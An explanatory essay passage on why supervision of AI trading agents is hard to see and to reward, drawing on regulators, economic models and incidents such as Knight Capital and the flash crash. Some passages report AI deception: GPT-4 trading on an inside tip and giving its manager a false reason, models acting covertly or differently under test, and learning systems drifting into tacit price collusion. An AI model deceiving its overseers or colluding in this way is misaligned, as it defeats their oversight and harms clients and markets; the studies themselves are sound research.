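In December 2025, Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* reported an FCA warning that banks' race to adopt AI agents brings new risks for retail customers. "Race" appears to be Reuters' word. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said the new risks came mainly from "the ability for something to be done at pace", which refers more to how fast agents act than to how hard banks compete.

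NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were all preparing trials with retail customers at the same time, and Rusu expected the first products early in 2026. NatWest planned to use its agent to handle complaints faster, while Starling's would set up budgets and standing orders at a customer's request. Lloyds thought that agents might one day invest savings automatically if customers agreed beforehand. All three banks were working with the FCA on their plans. They were competing to offer agents, but nothing in the report suggests that any of them cut supervision to launch first.

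In the UK survey of October 2026, most firms had deployed agents but few expected them to execute trades or make payments. Firms seem to have felt strong pressure to adopt agents but little pressure to stop approving their decisions. It may be too early to tell whether competition will lead firms to supervise less, since a firm has to adopt an agent before it can stop supervising it.

Competition between retail brokers is closer to the two-firm game. Several brokers already let customers' AI agents trade, so one that required a person to approve each order could lose customers to the others. This is a reasonable inference, but there are no figures on how many customers have switched brokers for this reason.

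Most other claims about competitive pressure are predictions, including the FSB's warning that firms may become less competitive if they do not adopt AI. According to Reuters, the research firm Gartner predicted that 40% of financial firms would use agents by the end of 2026, but also that companies in all industries would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear value. If Gartner is right about the cancellations, some firms are now hurrying to match agents that their rivals will abandon.

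Neither the UK survey nor Reuters describes a firm that stopped requiring human approval for AI agents because it had lost business to a less supervised rival. Such a case would be better evidence that competition presses firms to supervise less. The Chicago interviews describe something close to this, but for automated checks in 2012.

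## Why outsiders cannot see how much supervision there is

Clients can reward a careful firm only if they can tell it apart from its careless rivals. They see a fund's returns every month, but not how long the portfolio manager spent on each of the agent's proposals. Clients who try to find out more may face three kinds of obstacle, each with a different remedy.

### Three kinds of opacity

Model opacity means that nobody can follow how a system reaches its decisions. A language model calculates its output from billions of numbers, and its developers can't identify which ones made it sell a bank's shares. Tobias Adrian, a senior official at the International Monetary Fund, said that loan decisions made by agents are "a little bit black box" for supervisors, according to CNA's *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet*. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports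 that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that developers struggle to make their models "explainable, and replicable". If an investigator looking into a bad trade gives the agent the same data again and it buys a different share, she learns little about why it bought the first one.

A firm can learn a lot about a model it doesn't understand by testing it, for example on 1,000 past situations. But Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has pointed to evidence that some models behave differently in testing and in real life, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. If a trading agent did this, its test results would make it look safer than it is.

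Strategy secrecy means that a firm knows what it is doing but won't tell anyone else. For example, the hypothetical fund that trades on card-payment data would lose most of its profit if rivals learned of the signal and bought the retailer's shares first.

Some details of supervision are also worth hiding. For example, a fund's system might have to sell any share on which it has lost 5%. If rivals know this, and know that it has lost 4.5% on one share, they can sell that share to push the price down, wait for the forced sale, and buy cheaply. So a careful fund has a reason to keep its loss limits secret, and a fund without limits can give the same reason for saying nothing. But rivals could gain little from knowing whether a person approves each trade, how many proposals that person rejected last quarter, or who can use the kill switch.

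Because of supplier secrecy, a firm using an AI system knows less about it than the company that sold it. The supplier may not disclose what data it trained the model on, what standing instructions it added, or when it last changed them. This affects many firms, since UK respondents bought in over half of their most important AI systems. The firm remains responsible for a system that it may be unable to inspect. In October 2026 four UK regulators, including the FCA, said that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation deploying it, according to Legal 500. One of the four, the Competition and Markets Authority, also says in its guidance that using an outside supplier does not make a firm any less responsible for what an agent does.

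| | Who lacks the information | Who has it | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model opacity | Everyone | Nobody | Testing, and limits enforced by separate software |
| Strategy secrecy | Clients, rivals | The firm | Inspection by someone who agrees to keep the secret |
| Supplier secrecy | The firm, its clients | The supplier | Contracts that require access and notice of changes |

A client faces all three obstacles when a fund trades a secret strategy using an agent bought from a supplier. If he signs a confidentiality agreement, the fund can explain its strategy to him, but it still can't tell him what the supplier changed last week or why the model prefers one share to another.

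An inspector can still observe supervision without understanding the model, for example by counting the people who monitor it or checking that separate software blocks any order above $10 million. Supervision is often hidden because nobody has asked to see it or the firm has declined to show it, and both can change.

### Why careful funds are not paid for their care

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Suppose half of all used cars are worth $10,000 to a buyer and half are worth $4,000. A buyer who can't tell which is which will pay at most $7,000. If owners of good cars won't sell for less than $8,000, they leave the market. Buyers then realise that only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $4,000. No good cars are sold, even though some buyers would have paid $9,000 for one.

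The argument also applies to supervision. Suppose a $500 million fund can spend $3 million a year on supervision that cuts the yearly chance of losing all its clients' money from 2% to 1%. This saves the clients $5 million a year on average. If they could see the supervision, they might agree to pay an extra $4 million a year in fees, which would leave the fund and its clients each $1 million a year better off.

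If clients can't see how well a fund supervises its systems but believe that half of all such funds do it carefully, they will pay a fund at most $2.5 million extra. A careless fund keeps all of that, while a careful fund spends $3 million on supervision and loses $500,000. Some careful funds then stop supervising carefully. Once only 40% are careful, clients will pay only $2 million extra, so the remaining careful funds lose $1 million each. Eventually no fund supervises and no client pays for supervision, although everyone would have benefited if clients could see it.

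The problem is worse for funds than for cars because a fund can stop supervising at any time, whereas a good car doesn't turn into a bad one overnight. Even if 90% of funds were careful and clients paid each fund an extra $4.5 million, any careful fund could still save $3 million by stopping its supervision.

A fund has some reason to supervise even if clients never reward it, because a collapse would end its fees. If the management company's future fees are worth $50 million, cutting the yearly chance of collapse by one percentage point is worth $500,000 a year. That would pay for a sixth of the supervision in the example. Akerlof also described ways markets cope with the problem, such as guarantees, brand names and licences. A large bank's name is worth far more than $50 million, which may be one reason the best-known firms still have people make trading decisions.

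A clean record is a poor substitute for seeing the supervision. Suppose an investor thinks a fund is equally likely to be careful, with a 1% yearly chance of failure, or careless, with a 2% chance. A careful fund gets through ten years without a failure 90.4% of the time and a careless one 81.7% of the time. After ten clean years, the probability that the fund is careful is therefore

0.904 / (0.904 + 0.817) ≈ 53%

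The investor started at 50%, so ten years of watching have taught him almost nothing.

### How a manager can imitate skill

Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010) that a manager with no skill can produce the same returns as a skilled one for years by accepting a small chance of ruin.

Suppose such a manager has $100 million of clients' money. She keeps it in safe government bonds and sells a contract that pays the buyer $111.1 million if some unlikely event happens during the year, such as a very large fall in share prices. If the event has a 10% chance, a fair price for the contract is $11.1 million. In nine years out of ten the event doesn't happen, the fund keeps the $11.1 million, and clients see a gain of 11.1% (ignoring interest on the bonds). In the tenth year it does happen, and the fund pays out everything it has. The average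 gain is zero, as expected for a manager without skill.

The chance that five years pass without a collapse is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

If 100 managers do this independently, about 59 of them can show new clients five straight years of 11.1% gains. Because these returns hardly vary, their Sharpe ratio is very high, and the fund would almost immediately pass a test that needs 15 years to confirm a genuine ratio of 0.5. If one manager in ten is skilled and never collapses, and the other nine are imitators, five years without a collapse raise the chance that a surviving manager is skilled only from 10% to 16%.

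If the manager takes 20% of profits and pays out the rest each year, she earns $2.2 million for every year the fund survives. Allowing for the chance of collapse, she can expect to earn about $8.2 million over five years. Because the trading breaks even on average, all of this money comes from her clients.

Clients could hold back her fees for five years and pay them only if the fund survives. She would then have a 59% chance of receiving $11.1 million, so she would still earn $6.6 million on average without any skill. Making her invest in the fund would not reduce her expected gain, because the contract is a fair bet and her own investment breaks even on average, though the risk of losing her savings might put her off. Foster and Young prove that no payment scheme based only on past returns can reward skilled managers while screening out unskilled ones. Postponing bonuses or taking them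 back after losses does not solve the problem unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategy.

Cutting supervision can produce a similar pattern, with small yearly savings and a rare collapse, without any intention to deceive.

An AI system could also find the manager's trick by itself. Suppose a firm uses reinforcement learning to train a system on ten years of prices, with profit as the reward. If a crash has a 5% chance of happening each year, there is a 60% chance that the data will not include one. In data without a crash, selling protection against crashes looks like profit without risk, so training will favour it. The firm may then believe the system is skilled, and its clients will see the same impressive returns. Reviewing the system's positions would reveal the problem much sooner than reviewing its profits.

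### Delegating to people and to machines

Economists call this a principal–agent problem. A principal delegates work to an agent, which can be a person or a machine. The agent has more information about its own actions than the principal does, and their goals may differ. Investors delegate to a management company, which delegates to a trader, who may now delegate to an AI system. Information can go missing at each step. If the trader doesn't know why the AI bought wheat futures, he can't tell the company, and the company can't tell its investors.

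Jonathan Hall has applied this idea to AI trading in two speeches as an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), he asked whether neural networks could become "deep trading agents" that both select and execute strategies, and concluded that in theory they could. He warned that such agents might make markets more efficient in good times but leave them brittle and highly correlated, and that their incentives might diverge from those of regulators and the public. Hall called this an extended thought experiment and said he was not describing anything he saw in the market at the time. He also thought trading firms were rightly cautious, because many of the problems that worried regulators could also hurt the firms' own performance.

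Trading firms, like regulators, don't want agents that lose the firm's money, which is a good reason to expect some supervision even when no outsider can see it. But a firm has much less reason to worry about an agent that earns it money while making the market more fragile for everyone else.

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026, near the end of his time on the committee. Drawing on three case studies, he argued that AI agents may bring a "new age of delegation" but that neither delegation nor "principal-agent misalignment" is new, according to Legal 500. He did not call for new regulations, but stressed governance, transparency, accountability and agents' compliance with existing rules. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that he also warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten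 the supply of liquidity, meaning firms' readiness to buy and sell.

Hall's comparison with human delegation is useful because firms have long experience of employees who take hidden risks. But some of the methods they use on employees don't work on software. Suppose a trader could gain a $1 million bonus by hiding a loss, but would lose $5 million in future earnings if caught. A firm that catches such cases more than 20% of the time gives her a reason to be honest. An AI agent has no future earnings to lose, so its developers have to influence its behaviour beforehand, through training and limits. On the other hand, a firm can examine an AI agent more closely than any trader would accept. It can record everything the agent reads and writes, and test it on thousands of situations before giving it any money.

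Breeden said in June 2026 that relying on a human in the loop for all of an agent's actions is unlikely to be realistic, and asked whether firms can "observe and contain" what trading agents do if their objectives drift, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. If a firm can't observe its own agent, it can't give its clients reliable information about it.

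### When the agent writes the report

A manager often learns why an agent made a trade by reading the agent's own explanation, which can be false. *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn) describes a 2023 experiment in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had OpenAI's GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio. The model received messages saying that the company was doing badly and needed better results. It then received a tip about a coming merger, along with a reminder that management would not approve of trading on inside information. In most runs the model bought the shares anyway, then gave its manager a different reason, such as market trends. The researchers could see the difference because they could read private notes in which the model worked out what to do.

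The researchers designed the situation to create pressure, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so a firm can't use the experiment to estimate how often a current trading agent would do this. But the experiment does show that a manager who reads only the final report may miss what they would see in a record of the model's working.

Later models have also acted covertly in tests, but training can make this much rarer. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at Apollo and OpenAI taught models to reason about rules against deception before acting. Covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. Part of this drop may have come from the models getting better at recognising tests, the difficulty Breeden raised. If the 0.4% rate applied to trading, a firm making 10,000 trades a year would still have 40 that involved a covert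 action, though tests designed to provoke deception probably overstate the rate in ordinary trading.

### What investors, auditors and brokers can find out

Large investors can inspect a manager's supervision directly instead of relying on returns or reports. Before a pension fund invests $100 million, it can send people to the manager's office to read the log of rejected trades, interview the risk officer and ask for a demonstration of the kill switch. If this costs $100,000, it is only 0.1% of the investment. Someone investing $50,000 can't afford such a visit, but he can benefit from large investors' checks by investing on the same terms in a fund they have examined. The main weakness of a visit is that it lasts only a day or two and the approver knows she is being watched, so she may read proposals more carefully than usual.

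Auditors could look at a whole year. An ordinary audit of a fund's accounts checks that its assets exist and that their values are right, which says little about how anybody supervises its trades. But an auditor could also examine approvals, provided that the fund's software records when the approver opened each proposal and when she accepted it. Suppose she approved 5% of trades without opening the file. A random sample of 60 approvals will contain at least one of these with probability

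1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

An auditor can therefore learn more about supervision from sixty files than from decades of returns. The files can't show whether the supervisor read the ones she opened. To test this, the auditor could insert a few deliberately faulty proposals and count how many she rejects.

If such audits were cheap and credible, the market in the earlier example might correct itself. A careful fund could pay $300,000 for an audit, charge clients $4 million extra for its supervision and still come out $700,000 ahead. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers published in 1981, showed that this kind of disclosure can spread. Once the best sellers prove their quality, buyers assume that anyone who stays silent is below average, so the next best have a reason to prove theirs too. This works only if careless funds can't fake the proof and clients understand what it means. A careless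 fund can also state that "a human oversees all our AI", and clients can't tell from that statement how much supervision there is.

Reports of near misses could also help, because near misses are more common than disasters. Legal 500 reports that the FCA has confirmed its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. But clients might misread the figures if they saw them. A firm that monitors its agents closely will notice more near misses than one that barely looks, so it could appear more dangerous despite being more careful.

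Prime brokers, the banks that lend to hedge funds and hold their securities, see positions that a fund hides from its clients. They can limit how much the fund borrows and demand more collateral when its risks grow. This is a strong check on funds that trade with borrowed money, but brokers set these limits to protect themselves. The imitator in Foster and Young's argument holds enough in government bonds to pay the contract in full, so her broker is safe even if her clients lose everything. A broker may also see only part of a fund's business. Archegos, an American investment firm, had borrowed from several banks to build large positions in the same few shares, and none of the banks knew the total. When it collapsed in March 2021, Credit Suisse alone lost about $5.5 billion.

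Some managers refuse to run strategies they don't understand, whether or not clients ask them to. Hedgeweek reported in April 2026 that Martin Lueck, a co-founder of the computer-driven fund manager Aspect Capital, rejects trades he can't explain. This policy costs a fund some profit, because a pattern can be real before anyone can explain it. Clients can check the policy by picking ten of last year's trades and asking the manager to explain them.

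An explanation of a trade is most useful when it doesn't come from the agent that made the trade, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for buying almost anything. The manager therefore needs evidence from elsewhere. If an agent claims that it bought a retailer's shares because card spending had jumped, someone can check whether spending did jump and whether earlier jumps led to higher share prices. But giving a client that much detail reveals the signal, so a fund that still uses the signal will probably explain the trade only to a client who has agreed to keep it secret.

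## Which losses the firm bears and which fall on others

Clients may not see how well a firm supervises its systems, but the firm still loses money when they fail. If it paid for all the damage, it would have good reason to supervise them properly even if nobody checked. How much it pays depends on how much money it has, who was trading with it at the time, and what the exchanges do afterwards.

### A firm can lose only what it has

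As before, a firm profits from dropping supervision when the yearly gain (g) is greater than the added chance of failure (Δp) times the firm's share of the loss (bL), or g > bΔpL. But the firm can pay its share only if it has the money.

An imaginary trading firm would gain $8 million a year by dropping supervision, but doing so would raise its yearly chance of failure by one percentage point. A failure would cost the firm $1 billion and other people $3 billion. If the firm expects to pay its $1 billion in full, the added risk costs it an average of $10 million a year, which is more than it would gain, so it keeps the supervision.

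But suppose the firm has only $400 million of capital, the money left for its owners after it pays its debts. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested in a company, but its creditors can't claim their personal assets. A loss of $1 billion therefore costs the owners no more than a loss of $400 million. The added risk costs them only $4 million a year, so they drop the supervisor.

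| Whose losses count | Loss in a failure | Average yearly cost of the added risk | Is it worth dropping supervision to gain $8 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's, paid in full | $1 billion | $10 million | No |
| The firm's, up to its capital | $400 million | $4 million | Yes |
| Everyone's | $4 billion | $40 million | No |

The owners come out $4 million a year ahead, while everyone together, owners included, is $32 million a year worse off.

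The $600 million that the firm can't pay falls on its lenders and trading partners. They could charge for this risk in advance by raising the firm's costs by $6 million a year (1% of $600 million) if it dropped its supervisor. The owners would then again face a cost of $10 million and would keep her. This works only if the lenders and trading partners can see whether the supervisor is there. The people who stand to lose the other $3 billion may have no contract with the firm, so they couldn't charge it anything even if they knew what it was doing.

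With these figures, supervision pays for the owners only if they have at least $800 million at stake. Future profits count towards this, because bankruptcy would end them. If the firm has $400 million of capital and its future business is worth another $500 million, the owners keep the supervisor. If a bad year then leaves them with only $100 million at stake, the added risk costs them $1 million a year, so they have the least reason to pay for supervision when the firm is closest to failing.

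The calculation assumes that owners care only about averages. A founder with most of his wealth in the firm might pay much more than $4 million a year to avoid a 1% chance of losing it.

### A manager's bonus cannot fall below zero

A manager, rather than the owners, may decide how closely to supervise the system. Suppose her bonus is 10% of the firm's trading profit and is usually $2 million. If she drops supervision, the extra $8 million of profit raises her bonus to $2.8 million. In a year when the system fails, she gets no bonus, but she doesn't have to pay the firm 10% of a $1 billion loss. One more percentage point of annual failure risk therefore costs her an average of $28,000 a year (1% of $2.8 million), while dropping supervision gains her $800,000.

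If she paid 10% of losses as well as receiving 10% of profits, the added risk would cost her $1 million a year on average, and she would keep the supervisor. The risk of losing her job, if that cost her $5 million in future pay, would add only $50,000 a year. A failure would have to cost her $80 million before she preferred to keep supervision. So even a firm with plenty of capital, whose owners want supervision, may lose it if they leave the choice to her.

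### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital failed to prevent a very simple error even though it had a great deal to lose. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order settling its case against the firm.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

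In late July 2012 Knight installed new code to handle retail orders for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician mistakenly copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. On 1 August the retail orders activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders long after it had filled the original orders.

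From about 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced the limit, and the monitoring screen neither displayed it nor raised an alarm. While trying to fix the fault, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too.

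In about 45 minutes, a fault at Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It first put its loss at $440 million, but the SEC put it at over $460 million.

Knight's loss was four times its profit for 2011. Its shares fell by about three quarters in two days, and it survived by raising around $400 million from investors in exchange for securities convertible into shares. In December 2012 Knight agreed to a takeover by Getco, another trading firm, which was completed in July 2013. Knight also paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013), a small amount compared with the loss.

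Knight's loss gave other firms reason to be more careful, especially those that had never imagined losing so much in under an hour. But Knight's owners already stood to bear such a loss, and that didn't make the firm careful. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have caught the missed server. If a second technician's time had cost $1,000, the check would have been worth making even if it prevented a $460 million loss only once in 460,000 installations. Knight can't have gained enough by skipping it to justify the risk.

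Knight more likely misjudged the risk or never considered it. In an earlier, smaller accident in October 2011, one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send faulty orders. A firm that underestimates Δp will supervise too little even if it pays for the whole loss.

Limited liability and losses to others explain little here. Knight's orders moved other people's prices, and in 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. But the SEC found that some participants got worse prices and others better ones. Knight lost money by buying at high prices and selling at low ones, so much of the $460 million went to the people it traded with, who as a group may well have gained from its mistake.

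### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In the flash crash, by contrast, many of the losses fell on people who had done nothing unusual. Two US regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated. According to their *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), at 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held.

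Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast the sale went. This left it open to a feedback loop. If traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If they then pass the same contracts back and forth, volume might rise to 40,000, and the algorithm would sell 3,600 even though there are no more real buyers. The regulators described high-frequency traders doing this. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts and bought only about 200 more than they sold.

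The futures fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and the price rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

A trader watching the algorithm would have had several minutes to notice the fall and stop selling. The company had made a sale of similar size within the previous year using a mix of manual and algorithmic trading, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. That sale took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. The earlier sale had a calmer result, but this may not be because humans were involved, since traders were already nervous about the Greek debt crisis on 6 May.

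The crash briefly erased $862 billion of share value, according to InvestmentNews' *Are high-tech market makers making a mess of the markets?*, but this figure is a poor measure of what people lost, because an investor who did nothing that afternoon got most of the money back within the hour. The lasting losses fell on those who sold at the bottom. Many of them had placed stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell if the price falls to a set level. Someone with a $40 share might set that level at $36, expecting to lose at most $4. If buyers have withdrawn by the time the order reaches the market, the share may sell for $20.

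About $2 billion of retail stop-loss orders were triggered in half an hour, according to notes by the broker Themis Trading on remarks by Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC. If the orders were filled at prices 10% too low, the investors who placed them lost $200 million. The 10% is an assumption, so the $200 million loss is hypothetical.

Whoever bought those shares made a corresponding gain. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, therefore think such events probably do little harm to markets' ability to direct money and spread risk, though they may temporarily shake investors' confidence. Schapiro was more worried, and pointed out that investors had taken money out of equity mutual funds every week since the crash, though those investors may also have been reacting to the news from Greece.

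Researchers and traders have disputed the cause ever since. Using records that identified the account behind each trade, Kirilenko and his co-authors found that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price before slower traders could. The regulators' report drew on an early version of this work, so the two aren't independent evidence. According to WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain*, most participants at an industry conference doubted that one sale could have caused the crash. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) lists other explanations, including a vicious circle in which less informative prices make traders less willing to trade, which makes prices less informative still.

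In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with placing about $200 million of orders that he planned to cancel, to make it look as if many people wanted to sell. The CFTC said he was at least significantly responsible for the imbalance in orders.

When several firms contribute to a crash, it is hard to make any of them pay for all of it. It would be even harder if several learning algorithms caused the crash by reacting to one another. The mutual fund company could have set a minimum price for its algorithm, at the risk of leaving its shares unprotected for longer. The company would have borne all of that risk, but much of the benefit would have gone to other investors with stop-loss orders.

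### Cancelled trades, trading halts and margin

After the flash crash, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. The cancellations covered 286 securities, according to the SEC's testimony that month. An investor who sold $10,000 of shares for $4,000 got them back, but one who sold for $4,100 did not.

Cancellation can also cause losses for traders who help to stop a crash. A trader might buy a $40 share for $10 and sell it for $25. Under the 60% rule, the exchange cancels his purchase but not his sale, so he has to buy the share back at $40 and loses $15. If he expects this, he will stay out of the next crash, when buyers are most needed.

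Exchanges can also limit the damage while it is happening. According to the CFTC, the E-mini already had three safeguards in 2010. The exchange rejected orders priced more than about 1% away from the last price, refused any order above 2,000 contracts (about $110 million), and had special protections for stop-loss orders. Such limits block typing errors such as an extra zero, but they did not stop an algorithm from selling 75,000 contracts, because it sold them in small pieces, each at a price close to the last one.

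The five-second pause seems to have helped more, since prices steadied immediately afterwards. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more short pauses, each followed by an auction to restart trading. But a halt works poorly if traders can trade elsewhere. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble and the consulting company Accenture, orders went to other venues and both shares kept falling. One Accenture trade took place at a cent, more than two minutes after the futures had begun to recover. This timing comes from CME Group, which runs the futures exchange and had an interest in showing that the problem was in the stock market. US regulators later introduced halts that applied on every exchange, but these did not prevent another disorderly morning on 24 August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of the shares they held.

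Clearing houses protect traders from one another's bankruptcy. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller, pays whichever side is owed money, and collects a deposit, called margin, from both. If a firm holds $1 billion of futures and the margin is 5%, it deposits $50 million. If the firm collapses and the futures lose 7% before the clearing house can sell them, the loss is $70 million. The deposit covers $50 million, and the other $20 million comes from reserves, which may include money from other members.

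Margin makes large positions more expensive, but it depends on what a firm holds, so a firm with nobody watching its system posts the same margin as a well-supervised firm with the same futures. A clearing house that collects margin once a day might also learn of a malfunctioning algorithm too late, since Knight Capital built up its positions in 45 minutes. When prices swing, clearing houses ask for more margin, which can force firms to sell into a falling market.

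### Whether these protections make firms careless

A firm that expects an exchange to limit the damage has less reason to prevent it, which economists call moral hazard. The firm in the earlier example would gain $8 million by dropping supervision, but its yearly chance of failure would rise from 1% to 2%. If it has enough capital to pay its $1 billion in full, its own expected loss would rise by $10 million, so it keeps the supervisor. The total expected loss is then 1% of $4 billion, or $40 million a year.

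Now suppose an exchange introduces a trading halt that cuts all losses in half. The added risk of running without supervision now costs the firm only $5 million a year instead of $10 million, so the firm drops supervision and its chance of failure doubles to 2%. The total expected loss is 2% of $2 billion, or $40 million, the same as before the halt.

A weaker firm, with only $400 million of capital, had already dropped supervision before the halt existed. The halt cuts its share of the loss from a failure from $1 billion to $500 million, but that is still more than it can pay, so it continues to run without supervision. The total expected loss for everyone falls from $80 million to $40 million. Moral hazard is therefore a stronger objection to protecting careful, well-funded firms than to protecting people from firms that already take too little care.

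It is hard to tell whether real trading firms respond like this. In 2010 the SEC introduced both trading halts for single stocks and a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access, so simply comparing accidents before and after can't separate the effects of the two measures.

A protection causes no moral hazard if it shields other people but still leaves the firm to bear its own loss. After Knight's accident, the exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. Cancelling all of Knight's accidental trades would have saved it most of its $460 million by taking profits away from the people it had traded with, and would have given other firms less reason to double-check their work.

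### Losses from AI agents in 2026

The losses reported so far from AI trading agents are tiny compared with Knight's. Finder's *What happens to your money* reports that on 22 February 2026 a bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small gift of cryptocurrency to a stranger on X and instead sent everything it held, worth about $250,000 by the bot's own account. An OpenAI employee had built it days earlier and given it $50,000. The stranger had jokingly asked for money to treat an uncle's tetanus. SMARTmania's *Šílená chyba umělé inteligence. Robot uvěřil vtipu a během sekundy rozdal miliony* reports that the bot meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent over 52 million. Nobody could reverse the transfer. The stranger sold most of the tokens for far less than their paper value because there were few buyers. The loss was about 1/1,800 of Knight's and fell mainly on the bot's owner.

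On 15 February the cryptocurrency platform Moonwell suffered a larger loss, of about $1.8 million, after a faulty update priced a coin worth over $2,000 at about $1, according to AzerNEWS's *Crypto exchange suffers loss due to AI* (2026). Within minutes, trading bots seized customers' deposits at the wrong price. AzerNEWS describes Moonwell's system as using AI, but the connection to AI is weaker in this case because the fault was a wrongly configured price feed, which could happen in any software. The losses did fall on customers here, and human approval made them worse. Moonwell's rules required special permission for urgent changes, which delayed the attempt to stop trading. A firm can let staff stop a system without approval even if starting it requires approval.

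Most other examples are small or involve no real money. The six models in the first Alpha Arena contest lost about $17,700 between them. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) reports that an agent run by Jake Nesler, a software engineer in Pennsylvania, made a string of losing trades in its first week, but with $100,000 of pretend money. The agent tended to pick large, stable companies, and Nesler repeatedly overrode it to make it take more risk, so human intervention doesn't always make a system safer.

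If a customer's agent makes a costly mistake, the broker is unlikely to pay. Finder reviewed the terms of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull, and found that customers bear the risk of investment decisions at all five. Robinhood also states in its disclosures that it doesn't control, supervise or audit the agents that customers connect. US investor insurance covers up to $500,000 of missing assets if a broker fails, but not losses from an agent's bad trades. The broker therefore loses almost nothing from such a mistake unless the customer leaves or owes it money.

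## When trading and pricing algorithms learn to act together

Knight Capital and Moonwell lost money because software went wrong. People can also lose money to systems that earn a steady profit, as their owners want. If several firms train systems on profit alone, the systems may learn to compete less with one another, at the expense of everyone they trade with. This can happen without anyone planning it, and a firm that benefits has little reason to check whether it is happening.

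### Pricing algorithms that punish undercutting

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market in which two sellers each learn what price to charge. Both use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates of the profit that each action in each situation will bring, now and later. After each round, the program moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the value implied by the latest result. If the old estimate is 100, the latest result implies 120 and the learning rate is 15%, the new estimate is 103. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, less often as training goes on.

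Each seller had a choice of 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the round before, so its table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The sellers could not communicate, and their instructions did not tell them to collude. Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain,

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

where π is a seller's average profit after training, πN is its profit under competition, and πM is its profit if the two sellers acted as a monopoly. Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, it ranged from 0.7 to 0.9.

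High prices could also mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete, so the researchers tested this by forcing one seller to cut its price for a single round. The other seller cut its own price in the next round, and both then raised their prices gradually, in most cases returning to the old level within five to seven rounds. In over 95% of cases, the first seller lost more from the price cut than it gained. When the researchers gave future profits much less weight in the programs' decisions, so that punishment hardly mattered, Δ fell from over 0.8 to 0.16.

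Adding sellers weakened the collusion but did not end it. Δ was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Δ fell below 0.6 when one seller kept entering and leaving the market at random.

### Two traders who know what a share is worth

Trading less than you profitably could is the trading equivalent of charging a high price. Imagine a share that normally trades at $100. Two traders know it is worth $112, and every 1,000 shares they buy push the price up by $1. If each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises to $108 and each makes $16,000. If each buys only 3,000, the price rises to $106 and each makes $18,000. But if one buys 3,000 and the other buys 4,000, the price rises to $107, and the smaller buyer makes $15,000 while the larger makes $20,000. As in the two-firm game about supervision, each trader makes more by buying 4,000 shares, whichever amount the other buys, but both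 make more if they both buy 3,000.

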